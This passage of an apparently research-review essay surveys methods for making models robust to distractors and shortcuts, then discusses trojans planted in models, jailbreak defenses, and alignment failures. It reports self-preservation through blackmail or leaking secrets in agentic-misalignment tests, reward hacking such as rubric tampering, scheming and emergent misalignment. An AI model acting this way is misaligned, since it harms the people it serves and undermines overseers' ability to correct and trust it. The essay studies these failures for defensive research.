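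Li and colleagues' own method largely avoided this problem. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets the weight of each layer. Accuracy was 94.6% with a misleading background, 94.0% with a misleading object and 90.8% with both. But the developer has to know the kinds of shortcut in advance to create the altered pictures.

A second test used a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Putting a similar watermark on every test picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark affected every model they tested, including large ones trained on web images.

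This test shows how easily a shortcut can go unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on accuracy only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. After this training, the watermark raised accuracy on pictures of cartons by 36 points instead of 30, but ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

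### How many environments does a model need?

Developers who cannot list the shortcuts could look for features that predict the answer equally well in different sets of data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels. In photos from one country, 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in photos from another. Pooling the photos would hide the fact that the link between cows and grass varies by country, while a cow's shape predicts the answer equally well in both.

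*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) keeps the sets apart and calls each one an *environment*. The model has two parts: Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, a classifier that uses those features. IRM chooses both to

minimise the sum of the errors Rₑ(w, Φ) over all environments e,

on the condition that, given the features from Φ, w is the best possible classifier in every environment separately. If Φ kept the grass, the best weight for it would differ between the two countries, and no single w could be best in both. In practice this condition is hard to impose exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. GroupDRO has no such condition. It can keep a shortcut as long as the shortcut lowers the error in the worst training group.

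*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs. In the paper's model, core features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the relationship between shortcut features and the label varies. If there are d separate shortcut features, IRM reliably finds the rule that uses only core features if and only if it has more than d environments.

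In this invented example, two shortcuts have equally variable noise. The table gives their average values when the label is +1.

| Environment | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only the first two environments, neither shortcut is stable, but their sum is. IRM therefore treats the sum as a core feature and uses it to lower the error. The third environment rules out the sum, because no combination of A and B has the same average in all three. Each extra shortcut dimension allows new stable combinations, so it requires another environment.

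The result assumes unlimited data from each environment, normally distributed noise, and knowledge of which environment each example came from. The inputs must also be a linear mixture of the core features and shortcuts, and the environments must differ enough that none is redundant. Real text meets few of these conditions. Nobody knows how many shortcut dimensions it has, but the number is probably large.

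Other methods need fewer environments but require stronger assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) reduces the requirement to a fixed number by using the variances and covariances of the features as well as their averages. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes a simple version with two environments. For examples with the same label, it subtracts the covariances among features in one environment from those in the other. The core features cancel out, and the method removes the directions that remain. This works only if every shortcut varies by a different amount in each environment. None of these methods can detect a shortcut that behaves the same way throughout the training data.

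When the mixture is not linear, training in more environments may not help unless they resemble the ones where the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can almost satisfy the IRM penalty while using only core features on inputs like those in training and all features, including shortcuts, on other inputs. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough in a new environment, such a model can be wrong more than 97% of the time. It is analogous to a language model that has learned to ignore only the listed kinds of distractor.

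The proof shows that the training objective allows such a model, but not that training would produce one. In practice, both IRM and GroupDRO helped Qwen3-4B resist cues left out of its training.

### Does pretraining already provide a rule for relevance?

These theories assume that a model must learn which features matter from the training examples. But a pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of text in which some details bear on a question and others do not, so it may already represent the difference. Training on distractors might then only activate a rule the model already has, and a few kinds of distractor could be enough to do that. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists removing shortcuts from pretrained models as an open problem.

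Alavi also tried retraining only a network's final layer, which can succeed only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. With the pretrained bird classifier, worst-case accuracy reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. With the cat and dog classifier, which was not pretrained, it reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. The two tasks also differed in difficulty and in the number of shortcuts, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

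Language models can also hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to pick one value from several competing candidates. On trials where the model picked the wrong one, a simple classifier trained on its final-layer activations still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. But the researchers trained that classifier on the right answers, so the result shows that the information was present, not that the model could identify which candidate was relevant.

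Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found that the shortcuts a model learns in fine-tuning can be partly separated from the useful things it learns. They split the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights into components and discarded the smaller ones. On a test of classifying online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by a shortcut by a factor of up to five and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. They regard the evidence as preliminary. It suggests that a model can learn some shortcuts and still have usable knowledge, although these shortcuts came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

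The most direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading association. For example, a model might say it is raining because the picture contains an umbrella, even though the day is sunny. The researchers told models that the image might contain misleading features, and asked them to describe these features first, then answer without relying on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

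| Model | Misleading images, plain prompt | Misleading images, with warning | Ordinary images, plain prompt | Ordinary images, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 41.9 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37.9 | 51.6 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

A warning in the prompt does not change a model's weights, so the models must already have had some ability to discount misleading features. They used it only when warned, and even then they got about half of the questions wrong.

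Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained the Qwen model on artificial images containing some of the associations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which they interpret as evidence of a general skill of avoiding distraction. But the most tempting answer was wrong in every training and test example, so the model could have scored well by learning to avoid the obvious answer. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, as we would expect if it had learned this. The test associations also belonged to the same broad types as the trained ones, such as objects that often appear together, so the test mostly measured transfer to new content within those types.

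Some results that look like a switch have simpler explanations. Yang and colleagues, who built the GSM-DC arithmetic problems, found that further training made models more robust to irrelevant facts even when the training problems contained none. The models may simply have become better at arithmetic. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces part of the effect of unrelated text to attention heads that copy information about its words into the model's computation. Training that weakened these heads would protect against many kinds of added text without giving the model any rule for deciding what is relevant.

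Fine-tuning can also easily teach a pretrained model new shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area always used the same sentence pattern. The models then completed 92% to 94% of the facts in the familiar pattern, and at least 90% even when antonyms had reversed its meaning. When the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. The largest model (13 billion parameters) did no better than the smallest (1 billion). Despite pretraining on trillions of words, the models treated sentence structure as relevant once the fine-tuning data rewarded it. The experiment never trained them to resist a shortcut, so it does not rule out that they already had a rule for judging relevance.

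If such training switched on a single rule, it should protect about equally well against every distractor that the model can recognise as irrelevant. But GPT-3.5 gained far more resistance to wrongly answered examples than to planted answers, which is hard to reconcile with a single rule. Several partial rules, each covering some kinds of distractor, would fit these results better.

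## Does broader training carry over to distractors nobody listed?

Training on more kinds of distractor usually improves resistance to new ones, in people as well as in machines. It is unclear whether learners pick up a general rule or a longer list of training distractors is more likely to include something similar to the new one. Some methods that do not use a list have also improved resistance to some unseen attacks, but they depend on choices developers must make without knowing what the model will face.

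### What people learn from varied distractors

Psychologists often study distraction with visual search tasks. A person looks for a shape, such as the only circle among diamonds, while one of the other shapes has a conspicuous colour. The odd colour slows people down, but this effect shrinks with practice.

In *Rejecting Salient Distractors* (2018), Vatterott, Mozer and Vecera tested whether this practice helps people ignore a distractor in a colour they have not seen before. In the first experiment, people who had practised in a varied environment ignored a new colour better than those who had practised in a more uniform one. In the second and third experiments, the distractor's colour changed from one block of trials to the next, and after four colours people could ignore further new ones effectively.

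Anderson (2026), in *Distinct underlying mechanisms contribute to learning-dependent distractor rejection*, found that people learn to ignore specific colours and distractors in general at the same time. He had 26 people search for a shape on two days. On the first day, one colour appeared in 53% of the trials with a distractor, and three others appeared in about 16% each. People were faster when the distractor had the common colour, but they also got better at ignoring the rare ones. On the second day, all the colours were about equally common and there was a fifth, new one. The advantage for the common colour had disappeared, but the general improvement remained. Distractors in the rare colours slowed people about 40% less than on the first day, and the new colour did not clearly slow them more than the rare ones did.

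People may have learned a general skill, but there are simpler explanations. Every shape except the oddly coloured one was green, so people may have learned to look for green, which would not help them ignore a flashing green shape. The new colour could also be close to a familiar one, since people for whom red was new, for example, had already practised with orange. Anderson had also told everyone that the oddly coloured shape was never the target, so people already knew the rule and only had to get better at applying it. Everyone practised with four colours, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety was necessary.

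People may also have learned to ignore the new colour during the test. In *Learned distractor rejection*, Savelson, Hauck and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment by Vatterott and Vecera three times. The usual analysis, which splits each block of trials, did not reproduce the original effect, but a finer analysis showed that people learned very quickly. The shortest stretch of trials that Anderson analysed included about 26 with the new colour, so fast learning may have hidden an initial difference.

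### More kinds of noise

Speech researchers started testing the effect of varied training noise years ago, because a program that removes background noise will have to handle noises that weren't in its training data. *Supervised Speech Separation Based on Deep Learning* (2017) describes a network trained on 10,000 noises that did much better on unseen noises than the same network trained on 100. On average, the network trained on 10,000 noises performed as well as networks trained on other segments of the test noises.

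In *Scaling Speech Enhancement in Unseen Environments with Noise Embeddings*, Keren, Han and Schuller (2018) measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong after a network had cleaned up the recording. The error rate was 34.0% without cleaning, 21.5% with the network trained on 200 noises, 20.5% with 1,000 and 16.8% with 16,784. Clean speech had an error rate of 4.2%, so training on the largest set removed about 58% of the errors that noise had added, compared with 42% for the smallest.

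Variety may not explain all of this gain, because the larger sets also contained more noise. Each clip lasted ten seconds, so the smallest set contained about half an hour of noise and the largest about 47 hours. The test clips came from the same collection as the training clips and covered the same broad range of sounds. If a test clip contained a barking dog, some training clips probably did too, so the experiment mainly shows transfer to new content.

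Kolbæk (2018), in *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning*, kept the amount of training data fixed at 24,010 noisy recordings of one speaker and changed only the number of noise types. The table shows how much each network improved an automatic estimate of speech intelligibility. Before processing, the estimate was 0.70 with bus noise and 0.69 with the sound effects. An asterisk marks noise types the network had trained on.

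| Noise types in training | Improvement with bus noise | Improvement with sound effects |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speech-like noise | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| Babble (many voices at once) | −0.058 | 0.028 |
| Steady noise and babble | 0.003 | 0.038 |
| The same two plus street noise | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| The same three plus pedestrian areas | 0.114 | 0.078 |
| The same four plus cafés | 0.118 | 0.092 |
| The same five plus buses | 0.130* | 0.093 |
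| The same six plus sound effects | 0.128* | 0.119* |

Adding babble to the steady noise almost eliminated the improvement on bus noise, even though it made the training more varied. Adding street noise then brought the improvement to 86% of what the network achieved after training on bus noise itself, and the next two types added very little. This suggests that one similar noise in training mattered more than the number of types. Kolbæk notes that the street, pedestrian, café and bus noises are quite alike.

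The results for sound effects are more encouraging. The effects included animals, explosions and slamming doors, and Kolbæk regards them as radically different from the other types. Yet training on the other six types gave 78% of the improvement achieved when training included sound effects. Some of the 1,260 effects may have resembled street or café noise, but Kolbæk did not measure how similar they were.

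### Varied scenes for robots

Variety also helped in recent robot experiments, mostly against the kind of change that the developers varied. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), researchers trained a robot model either on one object in up to 16 scenes or on up to eight objects in one scene each. With the better of two training methods, adding scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 36.5 percentage points. With unseen objects, both methods at first made the model worse than before this training, and it recovered only with the better method as scenes were added. Varying the objects carried over only with eight objects, and the model did worse than before with one or four.

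The robot has to handle the objects in this experiment, so they are not distractors, but much of the scene is. The result suggests that varying the background may help with new backgrounds, but a developer who cannot anticipate the next distractor does not know what else to vary.

Two other studies kept the amount of data fixed, as Kolbæk did, and show that variety can help even without more data. *EgoVerse* (2026) used recordings of people folding clothes and placing a cup on a saucer in up to 16 scenes. More scenes consistently lowered the error in the model's predicted movements. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026) spread 200 demonstrations over different numbers of simulated scenes. Robots with wide-angle cameras coped better with new scenes when the demonstrations covered more scenes.

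In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success under changes of camera viewpoint from 27% to 43%, and also improved performance with varied lighting and distractors. But the viewpoint gain was only 16 points for a hundredfold increase in environments, so adding variety can be an inefficient way to prepare for unanticipated conditions.

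### Did the model learn a rule?

*Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) describes two reasons why varied training might help with new tasks in general. A model trained on many tasks may do better by learning a general method than by memorising each task. Alternatively, more varied training may be more likely to cover what comes up in the test. The paper argues for the first explanation and leaves the second to future work.

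The second explanation, *coverage*, could produce steady gains from variety without any general rule. Suppose that training on one kind of distractor protects against 2% of all possible kinds, namely those most similar to it. If a developer picks k kinds at random, the share of possible kinds that the training covers will be about

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ.

This is 18% for 10 kinds and 87% for 100. The numbers are invented, but they show why a rising score on new distractors does not establish that a model has learned to recognise what is irrelevant.

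Some evidence suggests that broader training helps by covering distractors similar to the new ones. Mintun and colleagues found that image classifiers tended to handle a new distortion better the more it resembled one used in training. In earlier experiments, training on eight distortions gave little protection against a ninth. Other results are harder to explain this way. Training GPT-3.5 on more varied wordings of users' suggestions also helped it resist quite different kinds of cue, even though the wordings were all variations on one kind.

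Even when the training data is varied enough to reveal a general rule, a model may not find it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this on artificial problems designed to be hard. The best method fast enough to use in practice needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Methods for removing shortcuts also did poorly when the training environments did not differ in informative ways, and much better once they did. Variety therefore seems necessary in these problems, but a practical training method may also need far more data than it takes to identify the rule.

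A better experiment would increase the number of training kinds without bringing any of them closer to the test distractor.

1. Choose a test distractor and measure how similar each possible training kind is to it, using a measure that has predicted transfer before.
2. Build training sets with one, four and sixteen kinds, so that the most similar kind in each set is equally far from the test distractor.
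3. Use the same total number of examples in each set, and choose distractors that mislead the untrained model equally often.
4. Train a copy of the model on each set and compare it with a control.

Researchers could vary the number of kinds of distractor in training while keeping the nearest kind equally similar to the test distractor. If resistance to the test distractor grows with the number of kinds, similarity to the nearest one cannot be the whole explanation. If resistance stays the same, variety probably helped in earlier experiments because it brought the training distractors closer to the test distractor. Researchers could then keep the number of kinds fixed and make the test distractor less similar to the training ones. A model that had learned a general rule should lose little of its resistance.

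The results could still mislead because the test distractor can fall between the sixteen training kinds, which may help a model that only blends what it learned from each. Researchers would need to match the training sets on this as well as on distance to the nearest training distractor. They would also need to control how much the test distractor resembles the target. In *WorldAug* (2026), a robot's success rate fell substantially as more of the surrounding objects shared the target's colour. A distractor that shares the target's colour could be hard to ignore however similar it is to those in training.

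None of the experiments above meets these conditions, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full test. Kolbæk and the robot studies with fixed data separated variety from quantity, but not from similarity. Mintun and colleagues' 512 combinations of image alterations may allow a first attempt without new training, because they vary in both number and distance. Language models are harder to test because there is no established measure of similarity between distractors. The overlap between the attention heads that carry different cues might serve as one.

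### Showing the model what matters

A developer can avoid listing distractors by marking the relevant part of the input instead, as the reward for using the right hint did in NoisyInstruct. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, applied this idea to robots. They trained a small network to mark the parts of a camera image that matter for a task, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it has to pick up. Then they fine-tuned the robot model with

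total loss = error in the robot's actions + λ × mismatch between the model's attention and the marked areas.

Attention means how much weight the model gives to each part of the image, and λ sets the importance of the second term. When the two terms conflict, the method removes the part of the attention update that would interfere with learning the right actions. The method needs the marking network only during training.

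The test scenes contained three to five random objects that were irrelevant to the task and absent from the fine-tuning scenes. On four simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and making coffee, these objects lowered the average success rate of a model called π0.5 from 88% to 54%. With the new method, success fell only from 92% to 81%. The method also improved the three other models in the study.

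These are large gains against objects that no one had listed. But people must first mark what is relevant in enough examples to train the marking network, and some of those examples came from the same simulator as the test. The method also has no obvious way to protect against a distractor inside a marked area, such as a misleading label on the mug. Marking relevance is harder in text, where one sentence can contain both a necessary fact and a misleading remark.

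### Disturbing a model from the inside

*Latent adversarial training* changes a model's internal activations, instead of its input, to make it fail, and trains it to behave well despite the change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to protect models against failures without knowing which inputs cause them. This could work because many different inputs might cause a failure by changing the same internal state. For example, if dozens of jailbreaks all worked by weakening a signal that marks requests as harmful, training could weaken that signal directly and teach the model to refuse anyway.

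To write this down, divide the model into its early layers f and its later layers g. For an input x with correct output y, the early layers produce the activations f(x). The method chooses the model's parameters to

minimise the sum, over training examples, of the largest Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the disturbance to the activations, and ε limits its size. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but disturbs the input instead, using g(f(x + δ)).

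Casper and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could remove trojans, hidden triggers planted in a model during training. A model with a trojan behaves normally until the trigger appears. They planted eight in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random internal disturbances. For text models, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the numerical representation of each word rather than using newly written attacks.

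The clearest success was in image classification. The researchers tried several disturbance sizes and measured accuracy both on ordinary pictures and under 18 attacks not used in training. All of the best combinations of the two came from latent adversarial training. Overall, it improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was equally large for trojans triggered by a small patch in the picture, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features.

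Latent adversarial training helped less, and less consistently, on text. For a classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, its advantage over the ordinary method was about 1% for both human-written attacks and trojans. The researchers also planted trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, so that certain keywords made it produce nonsense. Latent adversarial training removed these trojans better than the ordinary method when they fine-tuned on one dataset, but removed the same trojans less well when they used another.

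Training sometimes made matters worse. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before, although Kaufmann and colleagues had found that it usually helped. In the Llama experiments, all three methods strengthened the trojans in some configurations, and a developer who did not know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

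Success also depended on which layer of the model the researchers disturbed. They tried different layers and kept the one that gave good accuracy and robustness, which was the third of 24 in the injury classifier and the fourth of 32 in Llama. The paper does not make clear whether the tests used for this choice included the held-out attacks. Comparing the best results across many disturbance sizes overstates what a developer could achieve, because nobody can pick the best size for an undiscovered attack.

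Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later made the method more effective in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) by choosing internal disturbances that pushed the model towards a particular unwanted behaviour. This improved resistance to jailbreaks and helped to remove trojans without knowledge of the trigger. Developers still had to name the behaviour they wanted to prevent, but they didn't need to know what might cause it.

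### Keeping internal features steady

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, defined what it would mean to generalise to an attack outside training. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that the training covers, and T(x) a larger set that contains all of S(x) and more. The model's expected loss is L_S if an attacker chooses the worst input from S(x), and L_T if the attacker chooses from T(x). The loss measured on the training examples is L_train. Then

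L_T − L_train = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L_train).

The first bracket is the extra loss from facing a stronger attacker, and the second is the usual difference in loss between training examples and new ones. A training method has *unforeseen adversarial generalizability* if the total gap is very likely to stay below some limit for every possible T. The limit can depend on T and the amount of training data. It can be infinite if the attacker can replace the whole picture, so protection against everything isn't required. Researchers can use the definition to ask how much protection remains as the attacker gets stronger.

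Dai and colleagues proved that the cost of a stronger attacker is at most a constant times the model's *variation*. If h(x) is the list of internal features that the model computes from x, its variation over a set N is

V(h, N) = the average over inputs x of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ for any x₁ and x₂ in N(x).

A model with low variation over T therefore loses little when the attacker moves from S to T. Because T is unknown, developers can measure variation only over S, which is useful if low variation over S guarantees fairly low variation over T.

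Broader training does not, in general, guarantee robustness to distractors nobody listed. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, and training alters only the first. A model could ignore the first number and react strongly to the second. Its output would then stay constant in training but change a lot when an attacker alters both numbers.

Dai and colleagues proved that a guarantee exists for some linear models and standard limits on the attack, if the model's most sensitive direction is at most B times as sensitive as its least sensitive one. For example, if B is 3 and a one-unit change to the input in some direction moves the features by 0.1, a one-unit change in any other direction can move them by at most 0.3. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, which excludes models that have learned to ignore only the changes on the training list. The researchers have no proof for neural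 networks, but they found that variation over S and over T rose together in hundreds of saved versions of a small image network, though only for L2 and L-infinity attacks.

Their method, *variation regularization*, is ordinary adversarial training with an added penalty for variation over S. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each of three networks classified correctly. In the "warping" column, the attacker could either use the training attack or warp the picture slightly. In the last column, the attacker could also change the colours or use stronger L2 and L-infinity attacks.

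| Network and training attack | Penalty | No attack | Training attack | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet, L-infinity | No | 85.9 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet, L-infinity | Yes | 72.7 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

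The penalty greatly improved accuracy under warping but hardly changed it under the training attack. A developer who tested only against the training attack would have seen lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and almost no benefit. Even with the penalty, an attacker who could choose freely defeated the networks on at least 85% of pictures.

The penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures less when the researchers combined it with a broader training attack, which could make any change that looked small to another neural network. Adding the penalty to this training raised accuracy against an attacker with four options from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. However, accuracy fell by about 7 points against L2 attacks alone and against L-infinity attacks alone. Doubling the training attack's budget raised accuracy against the four-option attacker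 to 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to about 72%. Training against a stronger attack therefore provided most of the protection that the penalty could offer, but with a much larger loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be too loose to predict a network's performance against an unforeseen attack. They used penalty weights from 0.1 to 1 for different networks, and a larger weight generally increased protection but reduced ordinary accuracy. Developers can measure that loss of accuracy, but not the benefit against an attack they have never seen. They could use one held-out type of attack to choose the weight and another for the final test. The same approach would work for choosing the layer and disturbance size in latent adversarial training, though the choice would still depend on how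 well the first held-out type represented the unknown ones.

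## Does training out known misbehaviour prevent kinds nobody listed?

Training a model out of one kind of misbehaviour usually reduces the same kind in unfamiliar situations, but there is much less evidence that it prevents other kinds. Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, and experiments from 2026 suggest that it can also cause broad good behaviour. However, most of those experiments tested for failures the developers already had in mind.

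### Where the analogy with distractors breaks

Some alignment failures, such as sycophancy and obeying a prompt injection, are failures to ignore a distractor. A developer can delete the distracting text from a prompt, then train the model to respond to the original prompt as if that text were absent.

Other failures involve no distractor that could be deleted. In tests of *agentic misalignment*, a model works as a company's email agent, reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by blackmailing an engineer or leaking secrets. Reading those messages is part of its job. If the model resorts to blackmail, it presumably does so because of a goal it is disposed to pursue, such as its own survival or the goal it was given.

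One disposition could cause many different kinds of failure, so training that changed the disposition might also prevent kinds nobody listed. This gives more reason for hope than there was with distractors. But training could also remove the listed behaviours and leave the disposition in place, and a model with a goal to protect might learn to behave well only when there are signs that it is being checked.

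### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest test of training against known failures. In it, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty and *reward hacking* (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). The target models were small (2 to 7 billion parameters).

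For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a method.
2. A monitor checks the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if general ability has clearly fallen.
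5. The agent shares the result and starts again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced progress across benchmarks. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives a mean of 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

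Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The researchers then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores and tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also improved held-out scores when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger.

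Variety mattered here as well. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise.

These results show that training can do more than teach a model to pass particular tests. But the researchers chose each held-out benchmark to share a mechanism with the visible ones, because "a fix for one need not transfer to another". In their example, a model that lies under pressure is failing differently from one that lies because someone instructed it to, so the researchers would not use one kind of lying to test a fix for the other. The Petri scenarios also targeted the same mechanism as the training. Of the four steps of novelty, the study tests new content and sometimes a new format, but not a new mechanism.

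Whether two kinds of misbehaviour share a mechanism is a matter of judgement. For reward hacking, the visible benchmarks included tampering with a grading rubric, while the held-out one used text adventures in which a player can earn more points by acting unethically. Success on the text adventures requires generalizing fairly far from the training, even if both involve chasing a score.

The comparison makes the gains look somewhat better than they are. The baseline was the untrained model, so some of the improvement could come from further training of any kind. The check on general ability could also miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

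Chen and colleagues have the data for a more informative test. They could measure power seeking, reward hacking and the other listed failures in the model trained against deception, then repeat this for every pair of failures. Improvement on a failure that the training never targeted would be evidence of a shared disposition. The test would also show whether fixing one failure worsens another, which they warn can happen. Because of that risk, they rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten together. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Both scores cover only the ten listed failures.

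### When consistency preserves a fault

Consistency training copies the model's own behaviour on clean prompts, so if that behaviour is already bad, training can spread it.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, applied one of seven kinds of consistency training, then measured the fault again. The table covers the two kinds that Irpan and colleagues had used against sycophancy and jailbreaks, and each figure is based on 20 runs. "Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training, and the "shortcut" models had learned to judge restaurant reviews by irrelevant words.

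| Fault | Training on activations: runs that improved | Average change in fault (points) | Training on responses: runs that improved | Average change in fault (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Shortcut | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

The same training that nearly always reduced reward hacking usually made sycophancy worse, although the increase after training on responses could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the models' initial behaviour. Irpan and colleagues began with models that behaved well on clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This is plausible, but the clean prompt in the printed example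 contains no guess for the model to agree with, so it is not obvious how those answers came to be sycophantic.

They suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one response to the next and strengthens faults that are stable. For example, suppose a developer samples three responses to each prompt and trains the model on the majority behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 30% of its responses, the majority will be bad about 22% of the time, so training pushes it towards good behaviour. At 70%, the majority will be bad about 78% of the time, and training makes the misbehaviour more frequent.

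Some of the evidence fits this account. Two models of different sizes gave much more similar responses when they were sycophantic than when they were hacking rewards. But a control that trained models on their own single responses, without comparing or selecting any, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. It did not increase sycophancy. Selecting for agreement therefore seems to explain the increase in sycophancy better than it explains the improvements. The control was designed for the other five methods, so it is weaker evidence about the large effects in the table.

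The risk may be smaller for the models most people use. With the other five methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in versions already trained as assistants.

Africa and Mani also found that the training had a side effect. The average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the fault being treated would have missed this. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from its developers, but they expect it to be a stable fault, and consistency training may preserve stable faults.

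### How bad behaviour spreads from narrow training

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

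If narrow training can spread bad behaviour this way, it might also spread good behaviour. How much to expect depends on why bad behaviour spreads, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers still dispute the reason.

Behaviour may spread mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance before any harmful training.

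1. Run the original model on the training prompts and average its activations, which gives a central point for the training data.
2. Run the same model on a new prompt and measure the distance from that point, as one minus the cosine similarity.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data.
4. Have a judge model score how evil its response to the new prompt is, from 0 to 100.

In tests with 822 real user prompts on 12 combinations of model and dataset, responses tended to be worse the closer the prompt was to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before the models' harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

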